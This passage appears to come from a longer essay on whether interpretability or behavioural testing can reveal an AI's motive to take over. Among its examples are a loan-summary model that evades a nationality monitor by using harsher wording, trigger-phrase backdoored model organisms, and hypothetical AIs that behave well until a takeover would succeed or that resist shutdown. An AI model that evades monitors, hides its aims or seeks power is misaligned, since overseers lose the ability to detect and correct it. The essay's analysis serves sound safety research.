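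The most common limit is to allow only linear recodings, such as rotations. Under that limit, the algorithm matched the network nearly perfectly in the names task only once the model was fully trained, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's success at the task. Geiger and colleagues list tasks in which researchers have found variables this way, including arithmetic, sentiment and board games. In August 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored such a variable non-linearly. Some small networks do store information non-linearly, though. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but admit they can't formally justify it. If an AI stored its motive in some other form, a search limited to linear recodings could miss it.

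Agreement under interventions also doesn't establish where the network represents a variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. The paper therefore requires each concept to have its own block of coordinates, so that changing the block amounts to changing the concept. Researchers can also require a recoding to work on cases they didn't use to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a recoding on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, it failed. Such testing looks like the best safeguard against mistaking the recoding's computation for the network's, but it covers only cases that researchers can try.

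A different criticism of these methods is that swapping can activate pathways that are dormant when the network runs normally, producing an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who use these methods, reply in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even explanations everyone would welcome can meet the critics' definition of an illusion. They attribute the illusions the critics found in practice to how the critics trained and evaluated their examples. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the defence is also pragmatic, since the explanations still let people predict and control the model. For motives, then, much depends on how well such explanations predict outside the cases that produced them.

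### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network in place of the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such versions still match the original on new kinds of input. They trained language-model-style networks on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the networks' internal states, for instance by grouping similar ones together. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of input but matched them less well on new kinds, such as sequences with a different structure.

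The simplified version sometimes failed on new inputs that the original handled, and sometimes did better than the original. So a simplified account of an AI's motives could make the AI look either safer or more dangerous on untested inputs than it is.

A theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) generalises this. Let *P* be the distribution of inputs on which someone checked an explanation, and *A* a rare set of inputs on which the explanation is wrong. Now let the inputs shift towards *A*:

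new distribution = (1 − λ) × *P* + λ × (*P* restricted to *A*)

Suppose *A* makes up one input in a thousand. The explanation then has an error rate of only 0.1% in testing. If λ is one half, so that half of the new inputs come from *A*, the error rate is just over 50%, although the network hasn't changed. According to the theorem, every explanation that simplifies the network has some set *A* like this. Safe tests include no inputs with a takeover option, so a low error rate in those tests puts no limit on the error rate for inputs that have one.

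The theorem guarantees that an explanation will be wrong somewhere, but the error could concern poetry rather than takeover. The theorem also doesn't apply to the full set of weights, which leaves nothing out, but nobody can read a motive from the weights without simplifying them. Nanda and colleagues could be confident in a short explanation of their adding network because they could check it on every possible input.

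An explanation of one model may also have to apply to others, since developers keep replacing their models and test most of their tools on earlier or smaller ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to share a mechanism. Parts of two models might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same place, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights. A finding can generalize in one of these respects but not another.

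Trott tried out some of these ideas on attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. Some heads concentrate on the immediately preceding fragment of text, and Trott looked for these in nine training runs of each of four small models. They appeared after roughly a thousand training steps in every run, somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their position in the network varied much more than their timing. Someone who had studied one of these models could have predicted fairly accurately when such a head would appear in another, but not where in the network it would be.

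Trott suspects that mechanisms carry over best between models when they operate on the units a model processes, such as fragments of text, and when they obviously help with its training task. Looking at the previous fragment meets both conditions, but an unwillingness to seize power probably meets neither, so this result gives little reason to expect a motive found in one model to appear in recognisable form in the next.

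### Calibrating a detector of motives

Developers could try training a detector on the network's activations instead of explaining the network. They would measure the detector's error rates on models whose motives they already know. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have the examples they would need to do this for strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

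Deceptive-looking behaviour can have quite different causes. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. A bluffing poker player, in contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, and would act differently if that belief changed.

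In one AI example, a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may equally have picked up a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities, without knowing that this fooled anyone. If researchers label the case wrongly, they will measure the wrong error rate.

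Researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to deceive. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model then intends to deceive anyone or is playing the part the prompt invites it to play. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answers may still be honest.

One recommended way to sort out such cases is to place the model in closely related situations, change what it believes, and measure how its actions change. This is behavioural science, so the internal detector depends on behavioural evidence for its labels and can be no better calibrated than that evidence allows.

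Smith and colleagues find model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, a promising way to address this problem, but doubt that they would be enough alone. In a well-known case, researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared, so they knew what the flaw was. But Smith and colleagues point out that such a model may also be carrying out a conditioned reflex, and that its beliefs and motives are about as hard to work out as any other model's. They have similar doubts about several other remedies, including relying on a model's written reasoning and collecting examples of deception from ordinary use.

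The calibration problem is worse for takeover than for deception in general. Researchers could train a model to want power, but they couldn't give it a real chance to take over to confirm that it would. And a detector that recognises motives people have planted may not recognise one that arose by itself. In the earlier example, the detector caught 80% of the dangerous AIs, so a clean reading lowered the probability of danger from 5% to 1.2%. If it caught only 20%, a clean reading would lower the probability to about 4.5%, and developers couldn't tell from the reading which detection rate applied.

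Still, the detector has to extrapolate from planted motives to natural ones, while behavioural tests are defeated by a sudden increase in temptation. The detector avoids that increase because developers can run it on safe inputs for both the model organisms and the AI they are worried about. Smith and colleagues note that in many areas of machine learning, methods developed on simple cases have worked on harder ones, though they would want examples of the harder cases to confirm it here. If the two extrapolations tend to fail for different reasons, a clean reading adds evidence to a clean behavioural record, even when neither would be enough alone.

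### What a reading has to tell

Even if all these problems were solved and a tool accurately reported what an AI wants, the report might still not show what the AI would do if it had the option to take over. Carlsmith's discussion of read access includes three cases that differ in how much the report helps.

In one case, an AI's goal is reported to be "blargle fjork". The report is true, but nobody knows what the words mean, so a forecaster who reads it learns hardly anything. Learning about the goal's form might help. For instance, if the AI always wants more blargle fjork and cares about the distant future, it would usually have a use for power, whatever blargle fjork is. To learn what blargle fjork is, people would have to study which situations the AI treats as containing it.

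In another case, the AI wants to be "helpful". The familiar word makes the report seem more informative than it may be. The AI's concept could match ours in every ordinary conversation and still leave open whether seizing power to cure a disease would be helpful. The report doesn't settle that question, and it adds little to what tests have already established about ordinary conversations.

Researchers could give the AI a written description of a takeover and check whether its internal representation of helpfulness becomes active. This would be safe and probably worth doing, but reading about a takeover isn't the same as having the chance to carry one out.

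If the representation did become active, it would be unclear whether the AI had made a mistake about helpfulness or had a different concept of it. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar problem with a network that almost always compares objects correctly but gets one combination wrong. Researchers can explain its behaviour with a simple algorithm that the network sometimes fails to follow, or with a more complicated one that includes the exception and fits perfectly. Under the more complicated explanation, the network never misrepresents anything. Researchers can therefore say that it has made a mistake only if they prefer the simpler, less accurate explanation, which they may have good reasons to do. But someone predicting a takeover decision needs to know about the exceptions, and descriptions like "it wants to be helpful" leave them out.

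In Carlsmith's remaining case, an AI wants to maximise oranges, and here the report is informative. Whoever controls the world can plant a lot of orange trees, so an AI with this goal and nothing to restrain it would probably take over if it expected to succeed. The word "orange" is also vague, since the AI might or might not count mandarins, or oranges that exist only in a simulation. But the AI has a reason to want power on any of these readings, so it doesn't matter for this question which is right.

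Even here, a forecaster who has identified one of the AI's motives also needs to know its beliefs, abilities and other motives to predict what it will do. An AI that wants oranges will decline the option if it badly underestimates its chances of success, or if it also has a strong aversion to breaking rules.

A further question is how much a report must predict before it counts as a reading of a motive. If it only has to state the goal correctly, "blargle fjork" counts, and a developer could have read access without being any safer. If it has to predict every choice, nobody has ever read anyone's motives, since people surprise even close friends. It seems better to judge a report by the question it is meant to answer. By that standard, the report about oranges is a reading for someone who wants to know about takeover, while the report about helpfulness is so far only the beginning of one.

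Under this standard, a reading of an AI's internals is tested by its predictions, as a behavioural theory is. The two may reach their predictions differently, and some philosophers think a motive is more than whatever yields correct predictions. But deriving a description of a motive from the weights isn't enough to show that the description will be useful.

### Concepts that humans may lack

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. If so, an accurate description of an AI's motive may have no translation into ordinary language, and the nearest English word could mislead people more than a nonsense word like "blargle" would. This possibility is more serious for more capable AIs, because a system that understands something better than any human does may divide it into categories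 that no human has thought of, and may have preferences about those categories.

The usual reply is that AIs and humans probably share most of the concepts that matter. Language models learn from human writing, and they could hardly predict what people will write about permission, deceit or power without representing something close to those ideas. Trott also discusses a hypothesis that larger models trained on more data come to represent things in increasingly similar ways. One possible explanation is that some ways of dividing up the world fit it better than others, in which case humans may have found many of the same ones. Whatever an AI wants, a plan to seize power has to deal with ordinary things like guards, passwords and the people who might switch it off.

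This reply is stronger for plans than for motives. An AI may need to think about guards much as we do, while wanting something we have no word for. Similarity between models is weaker evidence than similarity between models and people, because models could converge on concepts that are foreign to us. And a model can represent the human concept of permission accurately, as it must to predict human writing, without that concept influencing what it prefers.

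Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words, some for human concepts that people want to teach machines and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful word would apply in many contexts but still convey something precise. They demonstrated the idea with one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both words name concepts people already understand. For a concept that only the machine has, people would have to learn the word from examples of when the AI applies it. If all those examples come from safe situations, people could learn to use the word correctly in every one and still not know whether it applies to a takeover.

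## Whether a motive is an inner state or a pattern of behaviour

Two forecasters could agree about what an AI would do in every situation and still disagree about whether they had discovered what it wants. One might think they also need to learn about the state inside the AI that produces its actions, while the other might think they have nothing left to learn about its motives. Philosophers had this dispute about people long before AI. If motives are inner states, read access could provide a kind of fact that behavioural science leaves out, but if they are patterns in behaviour, it is another way of discovering the same facts.

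### Two accounts of a motive

Representationalists think that having a motive means having a particular kind of inner state. Friedman and Duede (2026) summarise this view in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, tracing it partly to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and then criticise how researchers apply it to language models. In their summary, the state must carry information, be able to cause things, have a content that the world can match or fail to match, and play the right role in the system. On this view, an AI wants power if something inside it represents its having power and moves it towards actions that it expects to bring power.

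Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, turns this kind of view into a research programme. He wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems that would list an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log records its goal of winning, its estimate that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and its resulting goal of making that move.

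Most interpretability tools find concepts, but Chalmers explains that a log must record whole thoughts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the AI could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log must also show whether the AI believes a thought or has it as a goal, because an AI that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start one. Chalmers finds that current methods are weakest at making this distinction. Probes can detect something like beliefs, but it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.

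He also separates attitudes that are active at a given moment from inactive ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and inactive ones in the weights. If an AI has a wish for power that it has never had a chance to act on, the wish would probably be inactive and could be missing from a log of the AI's activations during safe work.

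According to interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, having certain beliefs and desires means that one's behaviour, including what one says, makes sense as rational in light of them (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). On this view, a motive doesn't have to be any particular thing inside the system. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the view to language models and note that it requires only patterns in a system's overall behaviour.

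Dennett argued in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns* that beliefs and desires are more than a manner of speaking. He thought they are real patterns that allow people to predict a great deal with little effort and some mistakes. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Whether a cell is on at the next step depends only on whether it is on now and how many of its eight neighbours are on. One group of five cells, known as a glider, reappears in the same shape one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who recognises a glider can predict where it will be after 400 steps without working out the state of each cell, though they will be wrong if it runs into something. The glider is a real pattern even though the rules don't mention it. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person might occasionally fit equally well, with no deeper fact to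 decide between them.

An interpretationist need not prefer behavioural tests to interpretability, because the pattern of behaviour includes what a system would do as well as what it has done. Whether an AI would seize power if it could is part of that pattern, but safe tests never reveal it. An interpretationist can use the weights as evidence of what the AI would do. Similarly, a hairline crack in a glass is an excellent reason to expect the glass to break if filled with boiling water, even though the crack is distinct from the tendency to break.

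The two accounts often give the same answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and that store their beliefs and plans as English sentences. One agent started with the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited others and got help with decorating, and several of those invited came. Representationalists and interpretationists can both say that the agent wanted the party to happen, and neither has reason to object to the other's evidence. Representationalists can cite the sentence about the party in the agent's memory, which caused what followed, while interpretationists can cite the agent's behaviour, which makes sense if it had that desire.

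Some people object that an AI has no mind and so can't want anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by broadening the notion of an attitude until it covers even a thermostat, which has a goal in the sense that it aims at a certain temperature. Later, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls the things people converse with quasi-agents, which have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers takes the definitions of these terms from the interpretationists without claiming that they are correct about real belief or desire. For example, Congdon thinks that Anthropic's Claude "quasi-desires" to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. A quasi-desire for power would be as dangerous as any other desire for it, so a forecaster doesn't need to settle whether an AI has a mind.

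### What makes a state about power

In practice, the disagreement is about what evidence an interpreter may use. Chalmers returns to the problem of working out what a stranger believes and wants, which Davidson and David Lewis discussed in the 1970s. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Lewis admitted that nobody will ever know Karl that well, but an AI's developers have nearly all the equivalent facts about the AI: its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

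They lack a theory that would take them from those facts to a list of attitudes. Chalmers says that most theories of this kind rely on one or both of two ideas. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Certain neurons in the visual system fire when there is an edge at a particular angle, so on this view they represent such edges. The other is that what a state represents depends on its use, meaning the processing and behaviour it leads to.

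Information works well for identifying what a perception is about, but much less well for motives. A desire is usually about something that hasn't happened. An AI that wants to control the world has never controlled it, so none of its inner states can have been correlated with doing so. An interpreter therefore has to rely mainly on how a state is used. Chalmers gives the classic rule that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This rule is about behaviour. A representationalist will add that one identifiable state must drive the behaviour, but both sides look at what the system would do to determine what the desire is for.

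Representationalists and interpretationists can still disagree about what a system aims at. Suppose a thermostat is set to 70 degrees, but a fault makes it switch the heating off at 66. A representationalist can say that it aims at 70 and fails, because the setting represents 70. An interpretationist who looks only at its overall behaviour will say that it aims at 66. Whichever side is right about the goal, someone who wants to predict how warm the room will be needs to know the 66 figure, and would be wrong if they relied on the dial alone.

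Many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, which further complicates any attempt to find motives entirely inside a network. In Hilary Putnam's example, a person on a distant planet has the same internal states as someone on Earth, but the liquid in that planet's rivers is a different chemical that looks like water. When the two say "water", they mean different substances. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could include facts about an AI's environment, or describe its attitudes in terms that don't depend on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here". The second approach would usually be enough to predict a takeover, because the plan works the same way whatever the AI's thoughts refer to.

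### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block devised the best-known test for these accounts in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers listing every possible conversation of up to, say, an hour in which one speaker always replies sensibly, and storing the list in a machine. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far, and prints the next line. For an hour, it can talk about anything as well as a person. Block thought the machine still had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence it displayed belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it.

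The same construction works for motives. Suppose one AI wants power, makes plans to get it, and behaves well until a plan would succeed. A second machine has a table that lists, for every possible history of inputs, what the first AI would do next. The two behave identically on every input, including those that offer a chance to take over.

A representationalist will probably say that only the planner wants power. The table has no state that stands for power and influences its choices across many situations. It has a separate entry for each situation, and no entry affects the others. Interpretationists have a harder time, because their definition seems to give the table the same motives as the planner, which many people find absurd. They can accept this result, or they can add a requirement about how the behaviour is produced and so give up part of their view. They can also reply that the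 table would be far too long to exist, and that our ordinary ideas about wanting may not be suited to such a machine.

For someone worried about takeover, it makes no difference which view is right. If the table lists "seize power" as the response to a given opportunity, an AI that follows the table will seize power when that opportunity arrives, and the result will be as bad as if the planner had done it. So if only one of the two kinds of understanding reveals what an AI *really* wants, that difference could matter to whether we should blame the AI or owe it anything, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what the AI will choose.

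### When matching systems stop matching

That conclusion assumes that neither machine changes. But developers retrain and edit AIs, and sometimes damage them by removing parts or compressing the weights to save memory. Two systems with the same behaviour can respond very differently to the same change.

A small example shows how. One system multiplies its input by a single weight, which is 2. Another looks the answer up in a table. The only inputs either will ever receive are 1, 2 and 3, so they behave identically. Then someone trains both to answer 3 when the input is 1, and gives them no other examples:

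| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems before training | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The multiplier afterwards | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| The table afterwards | 3 | 4 | 6 |

To fit the new example, the multiplier has to change its weight to 3, which alters all its other answers, while the table changes only one entry. Nobody could have predicted this difference from even a complete record of the two systems' behaviour before training, but it is obvious to anyone who knows how they work.

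The same could be true of two AIs that both refuse every takeover option. One might refuse because it is generally unwilling to override people, and the other because of many separate habits. If their developers then trained both to be less deferential in arguments about medicine, for example, the general unwillingness might weaken everywhere while most of the separate habits survived. The AI with the more unified motive, which people might trust more, would then be the more fragile one. An AI might also gain the ability to retrain itself, and then how it responds to training would be part of how it behaves.

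A defender of behavioural science can reasonably reply that researchers can train copies of both AIs and see what happens, which is still a study of behaviour. If "how the system would act" includes how it would act after any amount of retraining, editing or damage, the multiplier and the table never matched. The more changes we include, the more we could learn about the mechanism from a complete behavioural account. But some of these changes affect particular internal parts. A researcher who removes a single weight and records the effect is studying behaviour and also doing interpretability research.

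### Removing the hidden terms

Even an excellent theory of AI motives that refers to states nobody can observe in an AI's behaviour might not predict anything that a theory about behaviour alone couldn't. In 1958 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel discussed the same problem for science as a whole in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*. Scientists introduce hidden things, such as forces and particles, to connect one observation with another. These hidden things seem unnecessary whether or not they succeed. If they don't connect observations, the theory doesn't need them, and if they do, it should be possible to state the connections directly.

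The logician William Craig had proved a few years earlier that leaving them out is always possible in a certain sense. His theorem applies to any theory whose consequences a computer could list one after another. Strike out every consequence that contains a hidden term, and call the remaining ones *O*₁, *O*₂, *O*₃ and so on. These make exactly the same predictions about observable things as the original theory. But an endless list is not yet a theory in the logician's sense, which needs axioms that one can recognise by a mechanical check. Craig therefore replaced each item with a repetitive version:

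*n*th axiom = *O*ₙ and *O*ₙ and … and *O*ₙ (*n* times)

Repeating a sentence doesn't change what it implies, but it makes the axioms recognisable. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, one counts the repetitions, runs the list to that number, and sees whether the sentence there matches the repeated one.

So any theory of an AI's inner motives that takes this form can be replaced by one that never mentions motives but implies the same behaviour, including when the AI has an option to take over. This supports the idea that mechanistic and behavioural knowledge don't differ in what they can predict. But writing down the replacement requires the original theory, because the replacement's axioms come from what the original implies about behaviour. The replacement also has infinitely many axioms and doesn't explain why they belong together.

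Hempel himself didn't accept that hidden terms were unnecessary, because scientists use theories for uncertain inferences as well as strict deductions. White phosphorus, for example, smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin, and catches fire at about 30 °C. Other substances might share any of these properties, so a sample that smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine won't necessarily catch fire at that temperature. But those two properties are a reason to think the sample is white phosphorus, and therefore to keep it cool. Craig's method would lose this inference, because it preserves only what can be strictly deduced.

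Inferences about an AI's motives are mostly of this uncertain kind. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 AIs of some type seek power, and that 60% of these hide their mistakes, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 30 power-seekers and 95 others hide their mistakes, so an AI that hides its mistakes has a 24% chance (30 in 125) of being a power-seeker. If all the power-seekers would take over if they could and none of the others would, we can again drop the hidden term and say there is a 24% chance that an AI that hides its mistakes would take over if it could.

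This rule is about behaviour alone, but nobody could have found it by counting takeovers. It depends on assuming that a single motive explains both the hidden mistakes and the takeover. Even if a prediction can be stated without referring to unobserved states, we may need to refer to them to arrive at it when there are no past cases. A behavioural scientist can assume a power motive too, so this need doesn't separate interpretability from behavioural science. The difference is that an interpretability researcher has some chance of measuring the motive directly.

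Chalmers also gives reasons for keeping the vocabulary of beliefs and goals, even though a detailed account of the algorithm will often predict an AI's behaviour more accurately. People might find such an account impossible to follow. It could also predict an action without explaining why the AI chose it, and miss what different actions have in common. Chalmers doesn't claim that goals provide the best explanation for every purpose.

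### Shepherds and rocket scientists

Carlsmith contrasts a shepherd's understanding of sheep with a rocket scientist's understanding of rockets. A shepherd may know very well how a flock will react to a dog, a gate or bad weather without knowing anything about a sheep's brain. A rocket scientist knows what the parts of a rocket do and can work out how a new design would fly. Both can predict, and the rocket scientist also seems to have an explanation, though it isn't obvious what this adds.

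James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that to explain something is to say what would happen if things were different. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but moving its needle by hand won't bring one, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm. To show that one thing causes another, and isn't merely correlated with it, we need to change the supposed cause in a way that affects the outcome only through that cause, and see whether the outcome changes.

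By this standard, the shepherd has explanations too. Someone who knows that the flock would have stayed put if the dog had been tied up can explain why the flock moved. Woodward doesn't require knowledge of an inner mechanism. The behavioural studies of AI also qualify, at least in part. Järviniemi and colleagues intervened on the circumstances by setting each feature of their test environments at random, and found which features affected misbehaviour. Developers who train copies of an AI on different data intervene on the causes of its motives. A shepherd can do something similar by breeding, as farmers did when they changed the wool and temper of their sheep over many generations without knowing about genes.

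The remaining difference is in the range of conditions each kind of knowledge covers. The economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated it in 1944 with a car on a flat, dry road. A driver could test the car and find a very exact relation between the pressure on the throttle and the top speed. The relation would hold under many interventions, since pressing harder makes the car go faster. But it might break down as soon as the road got steeper or a part of the engine wore out, and the driver could not predict this from the measurements. Someone who knew how the engine worked could tell which changes would upset the relation.

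Developers face the same problem with an AI that has behaved well in all its tests. They want to know which differences matter between those tests and a situation where it could take over. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched at about 2 °C in January 1986, the shuttles had flown 24 times, never launching below about 12 °C. Engineers who knew that cold stiffens rubber had warned the night before that the seals in the booster rockets might not close properly. Their managers overruled them, the seals failed, and the crew died. The flight record gave the engineers some support, but they singled out temperature from all the other differences between launches because they knew how the material behaved.

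It also left them unable to prove that the launch would fail. Rocket scientists generally do not trust calculation alone. They fire engines on test stands, and they still lose new rockets. Their understanding helps them identify what could go wrong and decide what to test. The equivalent for AI would be knowing which internal processes influence a refusal and whether the size of the prize is one of their inputs. Behavioural experiments can test the effect of prize size when the prizes are small. If developers found that the prize had no effect on the mechanism behind the refusal, they would have a reason to expect the same refusal when the prize was the world.

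A behavioural science that varies both circumstances and training meets Woodward's standard for questions about the effects of circumstances and training. It has more trouble testing whether a particular motive causes an action, because researchers would have to change the motive and nothing else that affects the action. Training an AI to care less about power may also teach it to talk less about power, or to recognise what its trainers are looking for. The AI would then pass more tests for reasons unrelated to the motive. Steering an AI's activations can be more precise, but a direction that researchers have labelled "power" may affect other things too. Researchers who can inspect the internals have a way to look for these side effects that researchers limited to behaviour lack.

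### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have used motives to explain people's behaviour for over a century, but some now doubt that these explanations are any good. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, accept simple motives like hunger but criticise broad ones such as the need to belong, the desire for status and the achievement motive. Their main example is the need for competence, which psychologists use to explain why people keep learning for years, why monkeys solve puzzles, and why both explore without obvious reward.

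Murayama and Jach call such motives black boxes. Saying that people explore because they need to master their surroundings doesn't explain what the need is or how it produces exploring. It is like imagining a smaller person inside who generates the will to act, and whose own will would then need explaining. Murayama and Jach think the explanation's success is a danger, because researchers may assume they have answered the question and stop looking. The comparison with hunger encourages this assumption. Psychologists once tied hunger to a physical lack of food, and a "need" for status sounds as if it has a similar basis, but researchers have found no such simple physical cause for the broad motives.

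Murayama and Jach accept that motives predict behaviour. Someone who assumes a need for competence can correctly predict behaviour that nobody had observed when psychologists first proposed that need. For this reason, they reject the old complaint that explaining behaviour by motives is circular. They would have little objection to such explanations if prediction were the only aim.

Their objection is that a motive known only by its effects is too poorly defined to count as a cause. Suppose psychologists want to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves marks in mathematics. They should hold other influences constant, and self-esteem seems to be one. But self-esteem might be part of the need for competence, in which case holding it constant would remove some of what they are studying. The definition of the need doesn't settle whether self-esteem is part of it. Statistics don't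 help much either, because psychologists can use them to show that two questionnaires measure different things, but not how the two motives differ.

The same problem would arise with an AI. If researchers found that a "desire for autonomy" predicted resistance to shutdown, they might ask whether it still did after controlling for the AI's general persistence at its tasks. More tests would not settle whether persistence is a rival explanation or part of the desire, because that depends on how the desire is defined.

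Murayama and Jach propose that behaviour is caused by what they call mental computational processes, not by broad motives. These processes are the steps by which a person or a robot gets from what it senses and remembers to what it does. They produce regularities, which people notice and describe as motives. Suppose an animal finds it rewarding to learn something new and tends to repeat whatever was rewarding. It will explore, persist with puzzles and get better at them. An observer might say it wants mastery, although no part of it represents mastery.

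This position draws on both philosophical accounts. Murayama and Jach treat the motive as a pattern that people find in behaviour, as Dennett does. Like the representationalists, they also want to know what is going on inside, but they expect to find processes that don't look like motives. If AIs are similar, a search for a state that represents "I want power" could find nothing in an AI that would still take power. A bundle of habits, such as acquiring resources, finishing tasks whatever the consequences and avoiding interruptions, could produce the same conduct. A forecaster who took the absence of a power motive as proof of safety would be seriously mistaken.

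A defender of motives can reply that something may be a cause even if it is made up of smaller things. The temperature of a gas is just the motion of its molecules, but raising it still raises the pressure in a sealed container, and engineers rely on this without tracking the molecules. By Woodward's standard, a need for competence would be a cause if changing it changed what people do. The reply works for temperature because we can heat a gas in many different ways and get the same pressure each time. It would work for a motive if different ways of strengthening the motive had the same effects on behaviour. Psychologists would have to show this, as would anyone who claimed to have found a motive in an AI.

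A concept can also be useful before anyone knows its basis. Biologists worked with genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, and their rather abstract definition helped them recognise the answer. This history gives some support to both sides, because the concept was useful without the mechanism and finding the mechanism was still worthwhile.

### Belief, acceptance and behaviour across contexts

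Interpretability researchers might hope to find the inner states that count as an AI's beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede think the usual method is unreliable. Researchers choose a candidate state, list what a belief or a desire is supposed to do, and check whether the state does it. One such list requires a belief to be mostly accurate, fit with others like it, work across many subjects, and guide what the system does. Friedman and Duede argue that states of quite different kinds can pass this kind of check.

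The main example is acceptance, an idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Somebody planning a building project might assume that it will cost as much as the highest estimate, because running out of money would be a disaster. The same person would name a lower figure if offered a bet on the actual cost. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief is supposed to depend on the evidence. We can therefore tell which state somebody is in by changing the stakes and the evidence separately and seeing what the person then takes to be true.

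A probe trained on statements labelled true and false isn't suited to telling what a model believes from what it only accepts. It could respond to both in the same way, since both can guide the model's output across many subjects. It might also have learned to detect what experts commonly believe, which is nearly the same as the truth in most sets of examples. The distinction between belief and acceptance could be important for takeover. One AI might behave well because it believes that people are monitoring it, and another because it treats this as settled whenever it would lose a lot by being wrong. The two would respond differently to evidence that the monitoring had stopped, and to a change in what they stood to lose.

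Friedman and Duede have similar doubts about desires and intentions. On one account, a system desires something if it has enough of eight features, including acting to bring the thing about, attending to reasons for it, and having its attention drawn to information about it. They suspect that we can learn as much about these features by offering a system different options as by examining its activations, and that perfect internal access may be neither necessary nor sufficient. On intentions, they discuss Williams's research on how a model writes rhyming verse. While the model was on course to end a line with "hat", the alternative "cat" also influenced what it wrote. Williams took this as evidence that the model was not really committed to "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that sensible human planners also keep a fallback in mind, and choose ways of carrying out a plan that leave that fallback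 open.

They compare interpretability with an old mistake in the study of brains, which was trying to work out what an animal's parts are for without knowing what the animal does. Nobody would discover that birds fly by examining a single ostrich feather. Biologists studying weakly electric fish first applied electric signals to the whole body, and learned how the fish respond to one another. They realised that prey produce much more localised signals only after watching the fish hunt. Testing those signals revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

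Representationalists can accept nearly all of this. Even if we need behaviour to find an inner state, the state may not consist of behaviour, just as an infection doesn't consist of the symptoms a doctor may need to identify it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that language models are in some ways easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to the models' internals but less behavioural evidence about them than about humans.

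The example of acceptance also has a direct answer. If belief responds to evidence and acceptance to stakes, they have different causes, and researchers can look for those causes inside the network. They could vary the stakes, record how the candidate state changes, and trace whether information about the stakes reaches it. They could then alter only that information and see whether the state changes too. Chalmers makes a related point about a network that played the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to decode the colour of the piece on each square, then changed the network's internal record of one piece from black to white. The network then made moves that suited a white piece, which is much better evidence that it was using the record than the probe's accuracy is.

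This answer shows that researchers need varied contexts, as Friedman and Duede say, but that they can measure something other than behaviour in each one. Friedman and Duede allow for this, since they limit their claim to present techniques, which they call inadequate "at least currently, if not necessarily", and consider mechanistic research worth pursuing as a smaller part of the work.

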